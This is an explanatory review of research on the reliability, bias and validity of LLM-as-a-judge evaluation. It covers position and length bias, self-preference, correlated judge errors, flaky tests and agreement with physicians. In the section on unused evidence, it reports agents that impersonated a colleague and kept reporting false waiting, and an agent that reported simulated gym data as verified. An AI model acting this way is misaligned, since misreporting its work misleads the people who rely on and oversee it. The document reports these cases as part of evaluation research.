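More detailed instructions sometimes helped. When GPT-4o judged how natural a conversation sounded, detailed instructions cut the variation from 28% to 10%, and also asking for step-by-step reasoning cut it to 1%. For GPT-4o-mini, the same changes raised the variation from 11% to 21% and then 47%. These percentages are rough because they are based on only four wordings. The method also estimates "quality" from the judge's own scores, so a judge that consistently rewarded the wrong thing could still do well on both figures.

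### How far to trust one verdict

A shop that wants to know whether to pay a particular refund can't do much with an average. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, estimate the risk that a panel of judges is wrong about one item, without using any correct answers. They combine three warning signs:

- $U$ is high when the panel's overall preference is close to even.
- $C$ is high when judges are unsure, or when their preferences differ from what the other judges' answers would predict.
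- $S$ is high when preferences shift after the answers swap places or the rubric changes.

They convert each sign to a percentile $z$ between 0 and 1 by comparing it with other items, and calculate

$$\text{risk} = 1 - \left[(1 - z_U)(1 - z_C)(1 - z_S)\right]^{1/3}$$

In one case, a panel of five judges split three to two in favour of the wrong answer. The percentiles were 0.841, 0.778 and 0.754, which give a risk score of 0.79. In another case, from a set of human votes on chatbot answers, the whole panel chose the answer that people had rejected. Counting votes would have made this verdict look completely safe, but the judges' preferences were unusually sensitive to the order of the answers, and the risk score was 0.97.

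Across five benchmarks, the panels' majority verdicts were wrong on 19% to 37% of items. In the half of items with the lowest risk scores, they were wrong on 6% to 24%. The score is useful for deciding which verdicts people should check first, but a low score doesn't guarantee that a verdict is right. A simpler method, which ranks items only by how close the panel's average preference was to an even split, gives much of the same benefit. The average error rate in its lower-risk half was 17.4%, compared with 14.7% for the full score.

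### Tests that pass and fail on the same code

Programmers call a test *flaky* if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails although nobody has changed the code. A test of isLeapYear for 1900 has nothing that can vary, but tests of larger programs may depend on a network connection, the time of day or how quickly another program responds.

Estimates of how common flaky tests are vary widely. *A Survey on How Test Flakiness Affects Developers* (2022) cites academic studies that found 0.5% to 1% of tests to be flaky. Google reported on its testing blog in 2016 that almost 16% of its tests were flaky to some degree, and that about 1.5% of all test runs gave a flaky result. Of the cases where a passing test started to fail, 84% involved a flaky test. *Taming Timeout Flakiness* (2024) found that 49% to 70% of the SAP HANA database's system tests were flaky, depending on how many times the researchers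 ran them. Most of the flaky tests failed in only 1% to 20% of runs.

A test that fails on average once in 100 runs has about a 90% chance of passing ten times in a row. The share of tests found to be inconsistent therefore depends on how many times each was run, as does the share of items on which a judge ever changes its verdict. Both figures are hard to interpret without the number of runs.

The usual remedy is to rerun a failed test and accept it if it passes once. *An Empirical Study of Flaky Tests in Python* (2021), which covered 876,186 tests, warns that this can hide real bugs that appear only occasionally. Even several tests failing together may not be strong evidence of a bug. Parry and colleagues found in *Systemic Flakiness* (2025) that 75% of 810 flaky tests belonged to clusters that tended to fail together for shared reasons.

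These rates come from ordinary software development, but similar problems can affect tests of AI-written code. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026) describes how network access, computing resources and the installation of other software can affect tests. Some benchmark maintainers now package the necessary software in advance so that grading can run offline.

Tests therefore aren't always more repeatable than learned evaluators, and Haiku 4.5's verdicts in Ayyagari's study were steadier than Google's test runs. Flaky tests are often easier to repair, though. About 70% of the flaky failures in SAP HANA were timeouts, which an engineer can find in a log and may be able to fix by allowing more time. When a judge's preference between two similar answers changes from run to run, there may be no such fault to fix.

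### From reliability to correctness

Disagreement sets a minimum on how often graders are wrong. If an output has one correct verdict and two runs disagree about it, at least one of them is wrong. A judge whose runs disagree 5% of the time is therefore wrong at least 2.5% of the time. Yagubyan's two judges reached different majority verdicts on 7 of 29 questions, so if every question had one correct verdict, at least 7 of their 58 majority verdicts (12%) were wrong.

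Consistent verdicts don't guarantee accuracy, because a judge can be wrong in the same way every time. Majority voting can even lower accuracy. If each independent run has a 70% chance of being right on a question, a majority of 11 runs is right 92% of the time, but if each run has a 30% chance, the majority is right only 8% of the time.

In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), 11 models scored essays. Each model was too harsh or too lenient by its own amount, which hardly changed with the temperature. Averaging a model's repeated scores therefore made the result more precise but didn't remove this error. Correcting for each model's average harshness made the scores more accurate, but they were still less accurate than those of trained human raters.

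## Bias, and errors shared with the model being judged

Averaging a model's essay scores left its harshness in place because harshness is a bias, an error that leans the same way every time. Random error pushes some scores up and others down, so much of it cancels out. If a judge's scores are off by $b$ on average, and vary randomly around that average with standard deviation $\sigma$, the mean of $n$ independent scores has an expected squared error of

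$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

Taking more scores shrinks the random part, $\sigma^2/n$, but does nothing to $b^2$.

Averaging repeated scores can make a biased comparison worse. Suppose a judge gives long answers half a point too much on a ten-point scale, and its scores also vary randomly by about one point. If two answers are equally good, the longer one will get the higher score about 64% of the time. Averaging 25 scores for each answer raises that to about 96%.

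Repeated votes from one model also tend to carry less information than the same number of independent votes. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), language models predicted the results of A/B tests, which show two versions of a product to different users. Sixteen votes from one model were worth 1.9 to 2.6 independent votes.

A test can be biased too. The pylint test that imports `get_annotation` favours programmers who happen to choose that name. Anyone who reads the import line can see that bias, whereas researchers have to run experiments to find a judge's biases.

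### Changing one feature at a time

The usual test for bias is to change a feature that shouldn't affect the verdict, keep everything else the same, and see whether the verdict changes. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues showed judges pairs of similar answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same result both times in only 65% of cases, and GPT-3.5 in 46%.

Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* that nobody has to know which answer is better to run this experiment, because changing the order of the answers can't change the right verdict.

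Running both orders and averaging the scores also partly corrects for position bias. Suppose a judge rates answer A above answer B by $d$, and adds a bonus $p$ to whichever comes first. The difference is $d + p$ when A comes first and $d - p$ when B does, so the average is $d$ and the bonus cancels. The verdict changes with the order only if $p$ is larger than $d$, so position matters most when the answers are nearly equal. Some verdicts will also change at random, but random changes should favour each position about equally often, so a strong lean towards one position is a sign of bias.

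Swapping the order of two answers can't cancel a length bias, because the longer answer is longer in both orders. Zheng and colleagues tested for this bias with 23 answers that contained lists. They had GPT-4 reword each list without adding anything, then put the reworded list in front of the original answer. GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude v1 each preferred the padded answer 91% of the time, and GPT-4 preferred it 9% of the time.

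Style is harder to isolate, because rewriting a sentence can easily change what it says. Minghao Wu and Alham Fikri Aji's *Style over Substance* (2023) instead compared answers with different deliberate flaws. The graders, some human and some models, tended to rate answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes.

### Position and length bias in newer judges

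Zarei and colleagues had four models summarise 200 science articles from the *Guardian*, and had four judges compare the summaries in pairs. The longer summary won 74% of the comparisons. That isn't all bias, since a longer summary may also contain more useful information. The researchers then had the models revise their summaries to about a tenth of each article's length. Winning summaries had been 13 or 14 words longer than losing ones on average. After the revision they were about one word longer, and the longer summary won 57% of the comparisons. The experiment can't separate the effect of removing a bias from the effect of removing useful content.

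When the two summaries were nearly equal in length and ties weren't allowed, swapping their order changed the judges' verdicts on 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the layout of the prompt. Choosing at random would change 50% of verdicts on average. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest rate, but its choices weren't random. When the article came before the summaries, the cases where it picked the first summary in both orders were 52 times as common as those where it picked the second in both. When the article came after them, it leaned towards the second. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judges favoured the summary next to the article, so someone who rearranged the prompt could reverse the bias without knowing it.

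These rates are high partly because the summaries were so similar. Allowing ties and having the judges reflect before deciding reduced the inconsistency by 44% to 65%.

Other judges show much less position bias. Norman and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the first answer 50% of the time, to within 0.2 percentage points. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) compared eight judges on one benchmark and found that the more accurate judges changed their verdicts less often when the order of the answers was swapped, with a correlation of −0.957.

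A recent model can still have a strong position bias. *BayesJudge* (2026) found almost none in DeepSeek-V4-Flash when the model compared summaries. On the same data, Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the same position in both orders 795 times, and it picked the second position in 794 of those cases. Haiku was also the most consistent judge in Ayyagari's study, but that study repeated identical prompts, so Haiku's consistency there did not reveal this bias.

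*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li et al., 2026) tested models on a related task, answering multiple-choice questions, by moving the correct answer from option A through to option D and comparing accuracy. With some prompts, the accuracy of the small model Qwen3-1.7B changed by as much as 57 points. Models that reasoned at length before answering were almost unaffected. GPT-5.2's accuracy changed by 2 to 8 points in English, depending on the prompt, but one prompt that produced a 3.6-point change in English produced a 20.8-point change in Chinese. A team that grades outputs in several languages can't assume that a bias that is small in English will be small in the others.

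### Whether judges prefer their own answers

In 2024, Panickssery and colleagues reported that language models favoured their own news summaries, and that models better at recognising their own text showed a stronger preference. Such a bias would be a serious problem for developers who use a model to grade its own outputs or compare them with a competitor's.

But a model may prefer its own answers because they are better. If a strong model writes the better answer in 80% of comparisons, a perfect judge will choose that model's answers 80% of the time. Researchers have controlled for quality in several ways. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares the judge's score for its own answer with a separate "gold" judgement of the same answer. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compares how different judges rank the same medical answer, so a difference between their rankings can't come from the answer's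 quality.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested a further explanation, which is that a model that can't answer a question is also likely to grade answers to it badly. Suppose a model that doesn't apply the century rule answers that 1900 was a leap year. If it then compares this answer with the correct one, it will probably choose its own, but it would probably choose the same wrong answer if another model had written it.

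They therefore looked at cases where the judge's own answer was worse than the alternative, and measured the probability that the judge voted for it. Then they replaced it with another model's answer to the same question, also worse than the alternative, and measured again. They counted only the difference between the two probabilities as self-preference. They applied this control to the experiments of four earlier papers, including Panickssery and colleagues'. Across 37,448 comparisons, the control left only 10.4% of the self-preference that the earlier methods would have reported.

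| Judge and task | Average vote for its own worse answer | Excess over its vote for another model's worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, exam questions | 65.4% | 23.3 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B, exam questions | 62.0% | 19.3 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, exam questions | 35.5% | 0.3 points |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 47.2% | −22.8 points |

The larger Qwen and Llama models still showed clear self-preference on the exam questions. GPT-4 gave less support to its own inferior summaries than to other models' inferior summaries, the opposite of what the 2024 finding would suggest. The summary result is less certain than the exam results because the exam questions have an answer key, whereas GPT-5 judged which summaries were better and may share some of GPT-4's preferences.

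Newer evidence is also mixed. In the study by Zarei and colleagues, GPT-OSS-120b both wrote and judged summaries, and overall it favored its own summaries no more than the other judges did. *Three Ceilings* (2026), a paper on markets for expert services, cites a 2026 finding that self-preference persists even when judges apply objective rubrics.

Qwen2.5 72B gave its own wrong answers 62% of its vote on average. Some of that was self-preference, and the rest probably came from gaps in its knowledge that affected both its answers and its grading. The cause may not matter much to a developer deciding whether a model should grade itself, because Qwen2.5 72B often missed its own mistakes either way.

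### Judges related to the model they grade

Using a different model as the judge doesn't necessarily solve this. Developers often train a model on text written by another model, and may then use that other model, or a close relative of it, as the judge. The trained model can score well because it has learned to write like the judge. Dawei Li and colleagues named this problem *preference leakage* in 2025. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) studied the wider problem of judges and answers from the same family of models. No judge graded its own answers, so any preference the study measured was for a related model's answers. The paper cites Pombal and colleagues, who found such a preference in 2026 among judges that graded with rubrics.

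*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) shows how shared mistakes can inflate a model's score even when the judge has no preference for a style or for related models. The researchers used one model's answers to multiple-choice questions as the answer key for grading other models. When the judge's answer was wrong, a model that made the same mistake got credit for it.

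Suppose a judge grades models against its own answers to 100 questions, and 80 of those answers are correct. A weaker model gets 60 questions right and misses all 20 that the judge misses, along with 20 others. If it gives the same wrong answer as the judge on 12 of the shared 20, it will score 72%, although its true accuracy is 60%. A stronger model can score too low. If it gets 90 questions right, including 10 that the judge gets wrong, it will lose credit for those 10. If it shares the judge's wrong answer on 6 of the 10 it misses, it will score 86%, although its true accuracy is 90%.

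The invented figure of 12 out of 20 matches how often real models agree on a wrong answer. Kim and colleagues studied 71 models' answers to questions with four options. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Most judges in the study overrated models weaker than themselves, and several especially overrated models from their own company.

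Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar effect when judges graded written answers. Nine judges, given no reference answers, decided whether answers by 39 models were correct. A separate multiple-choice test was used to measure how similar each judge was to each model. Like Cohen's kappa, the measure counts only agreement beyond what would be expected by chance from two models with those accuracies.

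All nine judges gave higher scores to models that were more similar to them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of the small Qwen2.5 7B's answers correct but only 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, even though Llama scored 51% on the multiple-choice test and the smaller Qwen scored 41%. The study can't prove that similarity caused the higher scores, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to a judge without also changing its abilities.

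Both studies also found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, even when different companies built them. Goel and colleagues saw this trend across 130 models. Faulty answer keys could explain part of it, because when a benchmark lists the wrong option as correct, two good models may both choose the right one, and the researchers will record a shared error. But if the trend is mostly real, then as models improve it will become harder to find a judge that is good enough to grade the best ones and different enough from them to catch their mistakes.

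### What a panel of judges adds

A panel of different judges seems like an obvious remedy. If three judges each make mistakes 20% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least two are wrong is

$$3 \times 0.2^2 \times 0.8 + 0.2^3 = 0.104$$

The panel's error rate is 10.4%, about half that of a single judge. If the three judges always make mistakes together, it stays at 20%. Real panels fall somewhere in between, and a formula from survey statistics estimates how many independent votes they are worth:

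$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

Here $k$ is the number of judges and $\rho$ is the average correlation between their errors. Three judges count as three independent votes if $\rho = 0$ and as one vote if $\rho = 1$.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine judges from seven model families. Given two sentences, each judge had to decide whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as correct if most of 100 human annotators had chosen it. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Even an unlimited number of judges with that correlation would be worth only 2.6.

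The panel was right on 72% of the items. Nine independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have been right on about 94%. The nine judges on the panel agreed unanimously on 319 of the 1,000 items, and 9.1% of those unanimous verdicts were wrong. Some of these verdicts may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since people disagreed about many sentences in the set. But the panel was worth only 2.7 independent votes even on the items where at least 80% of people agreed, and only 2.0 on RewardBench, where each comparison has a designated better answer.

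Other studies have found that a panel seldom does much better than its best member. *SLMJury* (2026) tried every three-judge panel from its five best judges. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models voted on legal questions instead of judging answers. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

| Study | Panel | Panel's accuracy | Best single model's accuracy |
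|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, sentence pairs | 9 judges | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Kohli, RewardBench | 9 judges | 92.7% | 95.5% |
| *SLMJury* | Best 3-judge panel | 89.6% | 89.6% |
| *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* | 15 models | 84.3% | 90.5% |

This comparison is somewhat unfair to panels, because a team needs correct answers to find out which judge is best. By Kohli's figures, the average judge was right on 67.5% of the sentence pairs, so the panel's 72% was an improvement over choosing a judge at random. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) found that combining different judges reduced their average bias, with the largest gain from adding a second judge. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used judges to check product information for online shops, a panel of 21 combinations of model and prompt was worth only 2.6 votes but still beat every individual judge.

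Mixing model families doesn't reliably make errors independent. In *SynthAVE*, errors had an average correlation of 0.53 within a family and 0.34 between families, so a new family added more than a new prompt did. In Kohli's study the family made little difference, and the highest correlation, 0.60, was between Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a correlation of 0.74 between the forecasting errors of Claude and Gemini models, while *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found only 0.12 between their deviations on a set of 62 questions. A team therefore can't tell from the companies' names how independent two judges will be on its task.

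*The Judge Knows When It Knows* suggests comparing how often judges agree with one another to how often they agree with known correct answers. If they agree with one another much more often, some of their agreement comes from making the same mistakes.

### Programs that failed together

People who work separately also make the same mistakes. In the 1980s, some engineers hoped to make critical software safer by having several teams write the same program and taking a vote among the programs' outputs. This technique, *N-version programming*, works best if the programs fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether they do.

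Researchers had 27 students at two universities each write a program from the same specification without discussing it with one another. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before entering the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared the results with those of another program they had checked extensively.

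Six of the programs never failed, and each of the others passed more than 99% of the tests. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 tests. They failed together on 1,255 tests, including two that eight programs failed.

Some of the shared mistakes resemble forgetting the century rule. The programs had to check whether three points lay on a straight line. They do if the angle at one point is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gave wrong results in borderline cases because of rounding. Knight and Leveson suspected that people tend to go wrong in the same places because some parts of a problem are harder than others. They didn't think the specification had caused either mistake.

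Voting would still have helped. The failure counts in the paper imply that an average program failed on about 702 of the million tests. If three programs were picked at random to vote, at least two would fail together on about 37 tests, a nineteenfold improvement, although the number would be about one if failures were independent. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) cites later work by Les Hatton that also found benefits without full independence. Kohli's nine judges gained much less from voting, with an error rate of 28% compared with 32.5% for the average judge.

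The experiment is also relevant to human-written tests, because two programmers can make the same mistake without having learned from the same faulty document. A colleague who writes the tests may also forget the 180-degree case.

### Evidence the worker did not use

A judge that makes many of the same mistakes as the model it grades can still benefit from seeing different evidence. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then spent 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. A judge that read only those reports would have had little reason to object, but the chat system's output showed what had gone wrong.

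Wang and colleagues found that unused evidence of this sort was common in 95 failed runs by six multi-agent systems. In 68 of the runs (72%), something in the record contradicted the mistake before the run failed. The agents acted on this evidence in only 7 of those 68 runs. In 41, an agent received the evidence but never mentioned it, and in 19, an agent acknowledged it and carried on anyway. One agent assigned to verify a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated", then reported the gyms as verified.

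The researchers estimated that an independent judge reading the unused evidence could have caught the problem in 70 of the 95 runs (74%), more than any other safeguard they considered. Similarly, if the refund judge looks up the purchase itself, it can catch a wrong date even if the judge and the agent are the same model.

The 74% is an estimate of what such a judge could have caught, because nobody reran the tasks with one in place. The annotator was also a language model, Claude, and the paper reports no check of its labels by humans. The study covered only failed runs, so it doesn't measure how often the judge would have raised false alarms on successful ones. The agents had often received the evidence and ignored it, and a judge might do the same unless its instructions specify what to compare.

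## Validity: whether the verdict measures what it claims to

*Validity* is how far a verdict measures the quality it is said to measure. A judge could look up every record, give the same verdict each time, and favour no position, length or model family, but still grade the wrong thing. People who design exams and questionnaires call the quality being measured a *construct*, and how well a score measures it *construct validity*.

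Suppose the online shop wants to know whether its agent's replies resolve customers' complaints, and its judge passes every reply that states a refund amount and a payment date. The judge always gives the same reply the same verdict. It sees one reply at a time, so order can't bias it, and it doesn't favor long replies. But it will pass a reply that gives a refund amount and payment date to a customer who asked for a replacement jacket. The shop treats the score as a measure of whether replies resolve complaints, but it only measures whether they contain refund details.

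### Steady scores for the wrong quality

Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, found a case of this in interview research. They had five models write one-sentence interpretations of what speakers meant in 712 excerpts from interviews with mathematics teachers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored the interpretations on Amazon Bedrock's ready-made criteria. Trained people also rated 60 of the interpretations, with three raters for each.

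The judge gave 59 of those 60 interpretations full marks for Coherence. In its explanations, the judge usually called an interpretation coherent if it contained no contradiction. A score that is nearly always perfect will be very repeatable, but it can't separate a good interpretation from a poor one.

The judge's Faithfulness scores varied more, but often in the opposite direction from the human ratings. In one excerpt, somebody says "Right, right, oh my god, that's a lot", and a model wrote that the interviewer was astonished. Human raters gave this 4.89 out of 5 on average, but the judge gave it 2 because nobody had explicitly mentioned astonishment. Another model turned a few words about being a maths teacher into "extensive experience as an educator", which the judge scored 5 and the humans scored 2.22.

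Amazon defines Faithfulness as staying grounded in the context provided, so the low score for "astonished" is defensible, if literal. The same score can be valid for catching invented facts in a summary but invalid for judging how well somebody inferred what a text implies. The judge was still somewhat useful here, since it put the same two models at the bottom as the human raters did, although it ranked the raters' favourite, GPT-5.1, only third.

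Writing the intended quality into the prompt doesn't guarantee that the judge will measure it. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested this on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations with rubrics. It reversed the meaning of each criterion without changing the conversation or response, so a judge that was applying the criterion should have reversed its verdict. The judge kept its original verdict on 83.2% of the responses by Google's Gemma and 67.8% of those by Meta's LLaMA. Some of these verdicts may have been right, because a response that never mentions aspirin fails both "recommends aspirin" and "advises against aspirin". But it would take a great many such cases to explain 83%, and it is more likely that the judge was often grading how good the response seemed overall.

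### One judge and two panels

Researchers usually argue that a judge is valid by showing that its scores agree with human ratings. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) uses an older dataset, SummEval, to show that this argument depends on which humans did the rating. SummEval contains 1,600 summaries, produced by 16 systems that each summarized the same 100 news articles. Three experts and five crowdworkers rated every summary from 1 to 5 on four qualities, and the dataset keeps the experts' ratings separate from the crowdworkers'.

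Narayanan had one model, Qwen2.5 32B, score all the summaries, then calculated the correlation between its scores and each panel's average. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

| Quality | Judge and experts | Judge and crowd | Experts and crowd | One crowdworker and the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.63 |
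| Consistency | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.63 |
| Fluency | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| Relevance | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.61 |

The judge seems fairly good when checked only against the experts' ratings, but useless when checked only against the crowd's.

The last column shows that the crowdworkers agreed with one another, so they weren't clicking at random. Narayanan tried six models from the same family as judges, the largest 64 times the size of the smallest. Average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 for the smallest to 0.55 for the largest, while correlation with the crowd stayed between 0.02 and 0.05, so a weak judge doesn't explain the mismatch with the crowd. The experts predicted the crowd's ratings no better than the judge did.

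The two panels seem to have responded to different things. The system that wrote a summary accounted for 18% to 34% of the variation in the experts' ratings but only about 1% in the crowd's, which is what chance would produce. The article being summarised accounted for 11% to 16% of the variation in the crowd's ratings, about twice the chance level. Perhaps the crowdworkers were partly rating how clear or interesting the news story was. Either way, their ratings can't show which system writes the best summaries.

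The usual check on human ratings would have missed this. To allow for noise in a panel's ratings, researchers can divide the judge's correlation $r$ by the square root of the panel's reliability $R$:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r}{\sqrt{R}}$$

The crowd's average ratings had a reliability of about 0.83, so the correction raises the average correlation from 0.039 to 0.043. Choosing the more consistent panel wouldn't have helped either. SummEval reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.49 for the crowdworkers and 0.41 for the experts in their first round. The experts' figure rose to 0.71 only in a second round, when they could see one another's earlier scores.

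That second round also calls for caution, because the panels differed in procedure as well as expertise, and which difference caused the gap is unknown. Narayanan tested one dataset, one family of models and one prompt. Of the 13 datasets Narayanan examined, only SummEval has the separate ratings needed to repeat the analysis summary by summary. Markus Freitag and colleagues found a similar gap in machine translation in 2021, with professional translators and crowdworkers ranking systems quite differently. Narayanan's study doesn't prove that the experts were right, and Narayanan warns against concluding that the crowdworkers did bad work.

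Panels don't always differ this much. *ClinConsensus* (2026) compared a small judge, Qwen3-8B, with two groups of physicians who had checked medical answers against rubrics. One group had 90 members, mostly residents still in training, and the other had 45, mostly fully qualified. On an accuracy measure where 1 is perfect, the judge scored 0.782 against the first group and 0.771 against the second. Two panels are probably less likely to grade different things when they check specific rubric items than when they rate "relevance" from 1 to 5. In either case, agreement with humans depends on both the judge and the panel, so the figure is hard to interpret without knowing who was on the panel and what they were asked.

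### When more than one rating is reasonable

One rater may think an output deserves more than one rating. A comment on a news site could be an insult or a joke between friends, and the instruction to mark "toxic" comments doesn't settle which reading counts. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this *rating indeterminacy*. It differs from ordinary disagreement, in which each rater has one answer and the answers conflict.

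Most rating forms allow only one answer, which can make the wrong judge look best. Suppose human raters would accept both "toxic" and "not toxic" for a comment, but choose "not toxic" if they have to pick one. Judge A also accepts both answers, but picks "toxic" when limited to one. Judge B accepts only "not toxic". On a form with one answer, B agrees with the humans and A doesn't, although A's full answer is the same as theirs. A is the better judge for a site that removes anything a reasonable reader might find toxic.

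Collecting more ratings of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. If raters split evenly between "toxic" and "not toxic", they may be two groups who are each sure of their answer, or they may all accept both answers and choose at random. Guerdan and colleagues prove that one-answer ratings can't distinguish such cases unless the form has a separate option for every combination of acceptable answers, such as a "maybe" defined as "both answers are reasonable".

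The researchers tested nine models as judges on 11 rating tasks. Judges chosen for their agreement with one-answer ratings performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen by comparing full sets of acceptable answers. In an earlier version of the study, with eight judges, the standard one-answer method ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet first and Mistral Small seventh on a toxicity task. Comparing full sets of answers put Mistral Small first, and Claude's decisions were 30% less consistent with the humans'.

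The datasets in this comparison recorded only one answer per rater, so the researchers had to assume how often people would also have accepted the other answer. They tried a range of rates based on how the models behaved. The study therefore shows that the standard method can choose a bad judge, but how often it does so depends on rates these datasets don't contain. Teams can measure those rates themselves at modest cost. In the simulations, collecting both kinds of rating for only 100 items worked almost as well as having full sets for every item.

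### Criteria that change during grading

The argument from authorship assumes that a test's author knew the requirement before writing it down. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine professionals who worked with language models try to specify what they wanted from a model's output. The participants had a model extract the names of people, companies and other entities from 100 tweets. They then used a tool that suggested criteria, collected their thumbs-up and thumbs-down grades, and searched for code or LLM graders that matched those grades.

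Participants needed criteria to grade outputs, but they developed those criteria as they graded, which Shankar and colleagues call *criteria drift*. Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them, for example, first required every extracted entity to be a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most were. One of these two also said twice that they had given a bad grade to an output they didn't think was bad, just to stay consistent with their earlier grades.

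All the participants wanted no hashtags in the output, but two of them interpreted this differently. If a tweet contained "#Nike", one didn't want the model to extract Nike at all, while the other wanted "Nike" without the symbol. Both got the same code, which checked for the "#" character. This was a valid test of the second person's requirement but not the first's. The first person only discovered what they wanted after grading several outputs.

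We can't tell how common criteria drift is from nine people working on a task that somebody else supplied. Someone who has handled refunds for ten years may revise their criteria less. But researchers still build on the finding. For example, *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) describes a scoring tool that helps users derive their criteria from outputs instead of asking for them at the start.

The reason for drift is also hard to tell from outside. A person who relaxes "all" to "most" may have realised that an occasional common noun does no harm, or may have got used to the model's output and lowered the standard. Either way, their early grades measure a different quality from their later ones, and a team that mixes them will be comparing its judge with two rubrics at once. Regrading the early outputs once the criteria have settled would fix this.

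### Agreement with physicians

Physicians who grade AI outputs have years of training, so their agreement with one another is a useful benchmark for a judge. Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, collected physicians' scores from seven earlier studies. They gave three leading models (GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) the published rubrics and compared the models' scores with the physicians' on five tasks. Two scores counted as agreeing if they differed by at most one point on a five-point scale, or by at most 10% of the maximum score on other scales.

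| What the physicians scored | Best judge's agreement with physicians | Physicians' agreement with one another |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses of difficult published cases | 87% (GPT-5) | 92% |
| Decisions about managing patients | 84% (Claude) | 95% |
| Emergency-department diagnoses | 91% (Claude) | 88% |
| Consultation notes | 82% (Claude) | 77% |
| Structured diagnostic reasoning | 68% (Gemini) | 67% |

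The table makes the judges look better than they would be in practice, because it shows the best of the three on each task and a hospital wouldn't know in advance which that was. On structured diagnostic reasoning, GPT-5 and Claude agreed with the physicians only 28% to 30% of the time. Claude was also the harshest of the three judges on the published cases and the most lenient on the emergency cases, so correcting for its harshness on the published cases would make its scores on the emergency cases worse.

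The columns also use different standards. The researchers compared each judge with the physicians' agreed or average score, where there was one, but compared the physicians with one another individually. An average usually varies less than one person's score, which makes it easier to match. The 82% and 77% for consultation notes therefore don't prove that Claude grades them better than a physician would. *PanCanBench* (2026), a benchmark on pancreatic cancer, has a fairer design. Two oncology fellows graded the same 424 rubric criteria, and the researchers compared the judge with each fellow separately and the fellows with each other.

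Buckley and colleagues then trained a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, on physicians' scores for between 2 and 46 cases per task. Its agreement with physicians on the published cases rose from 82% to 92%, the same as the physicians' agreement with one another. The method needs few scored cases, but it reproduces the panel's mistakes along with its judgement. The researchers write that the trained judge "inherits that panel's scoring preferences and biases", so its agreement with the panel can't show that the panel was right.

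They also found a problem that agreement between judges and physicians would not have revealed. They gave GPT-5 only the first 50 tokens of each published case, about 40 words out of more than 1,000. It still solved 42% of the cases by a standard that many studies use, which gives credit if the right diagnosis appears anywhere in a list of ten, and 12% when only its first choice counted. All the cases dated from after GPT-5's training data, so it hadn't memorised them. From the same amount of text, it earned at least 80% of the available marks on four of five questions about managing patients.

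A physician and a judge could agree that such an answer deserves high marks under the rubric. But researchers take the marks to measure clinical reasoning, which includes changing one's mind as test results come in, and a model given only 40 words about a patient's age and symptoms can't do that. The rubric partly measures how well a model guesses from a typical presentation. The validity problem is in the criteria the experts wrote, so a judge that applied them more accurately wouldn't fix it.

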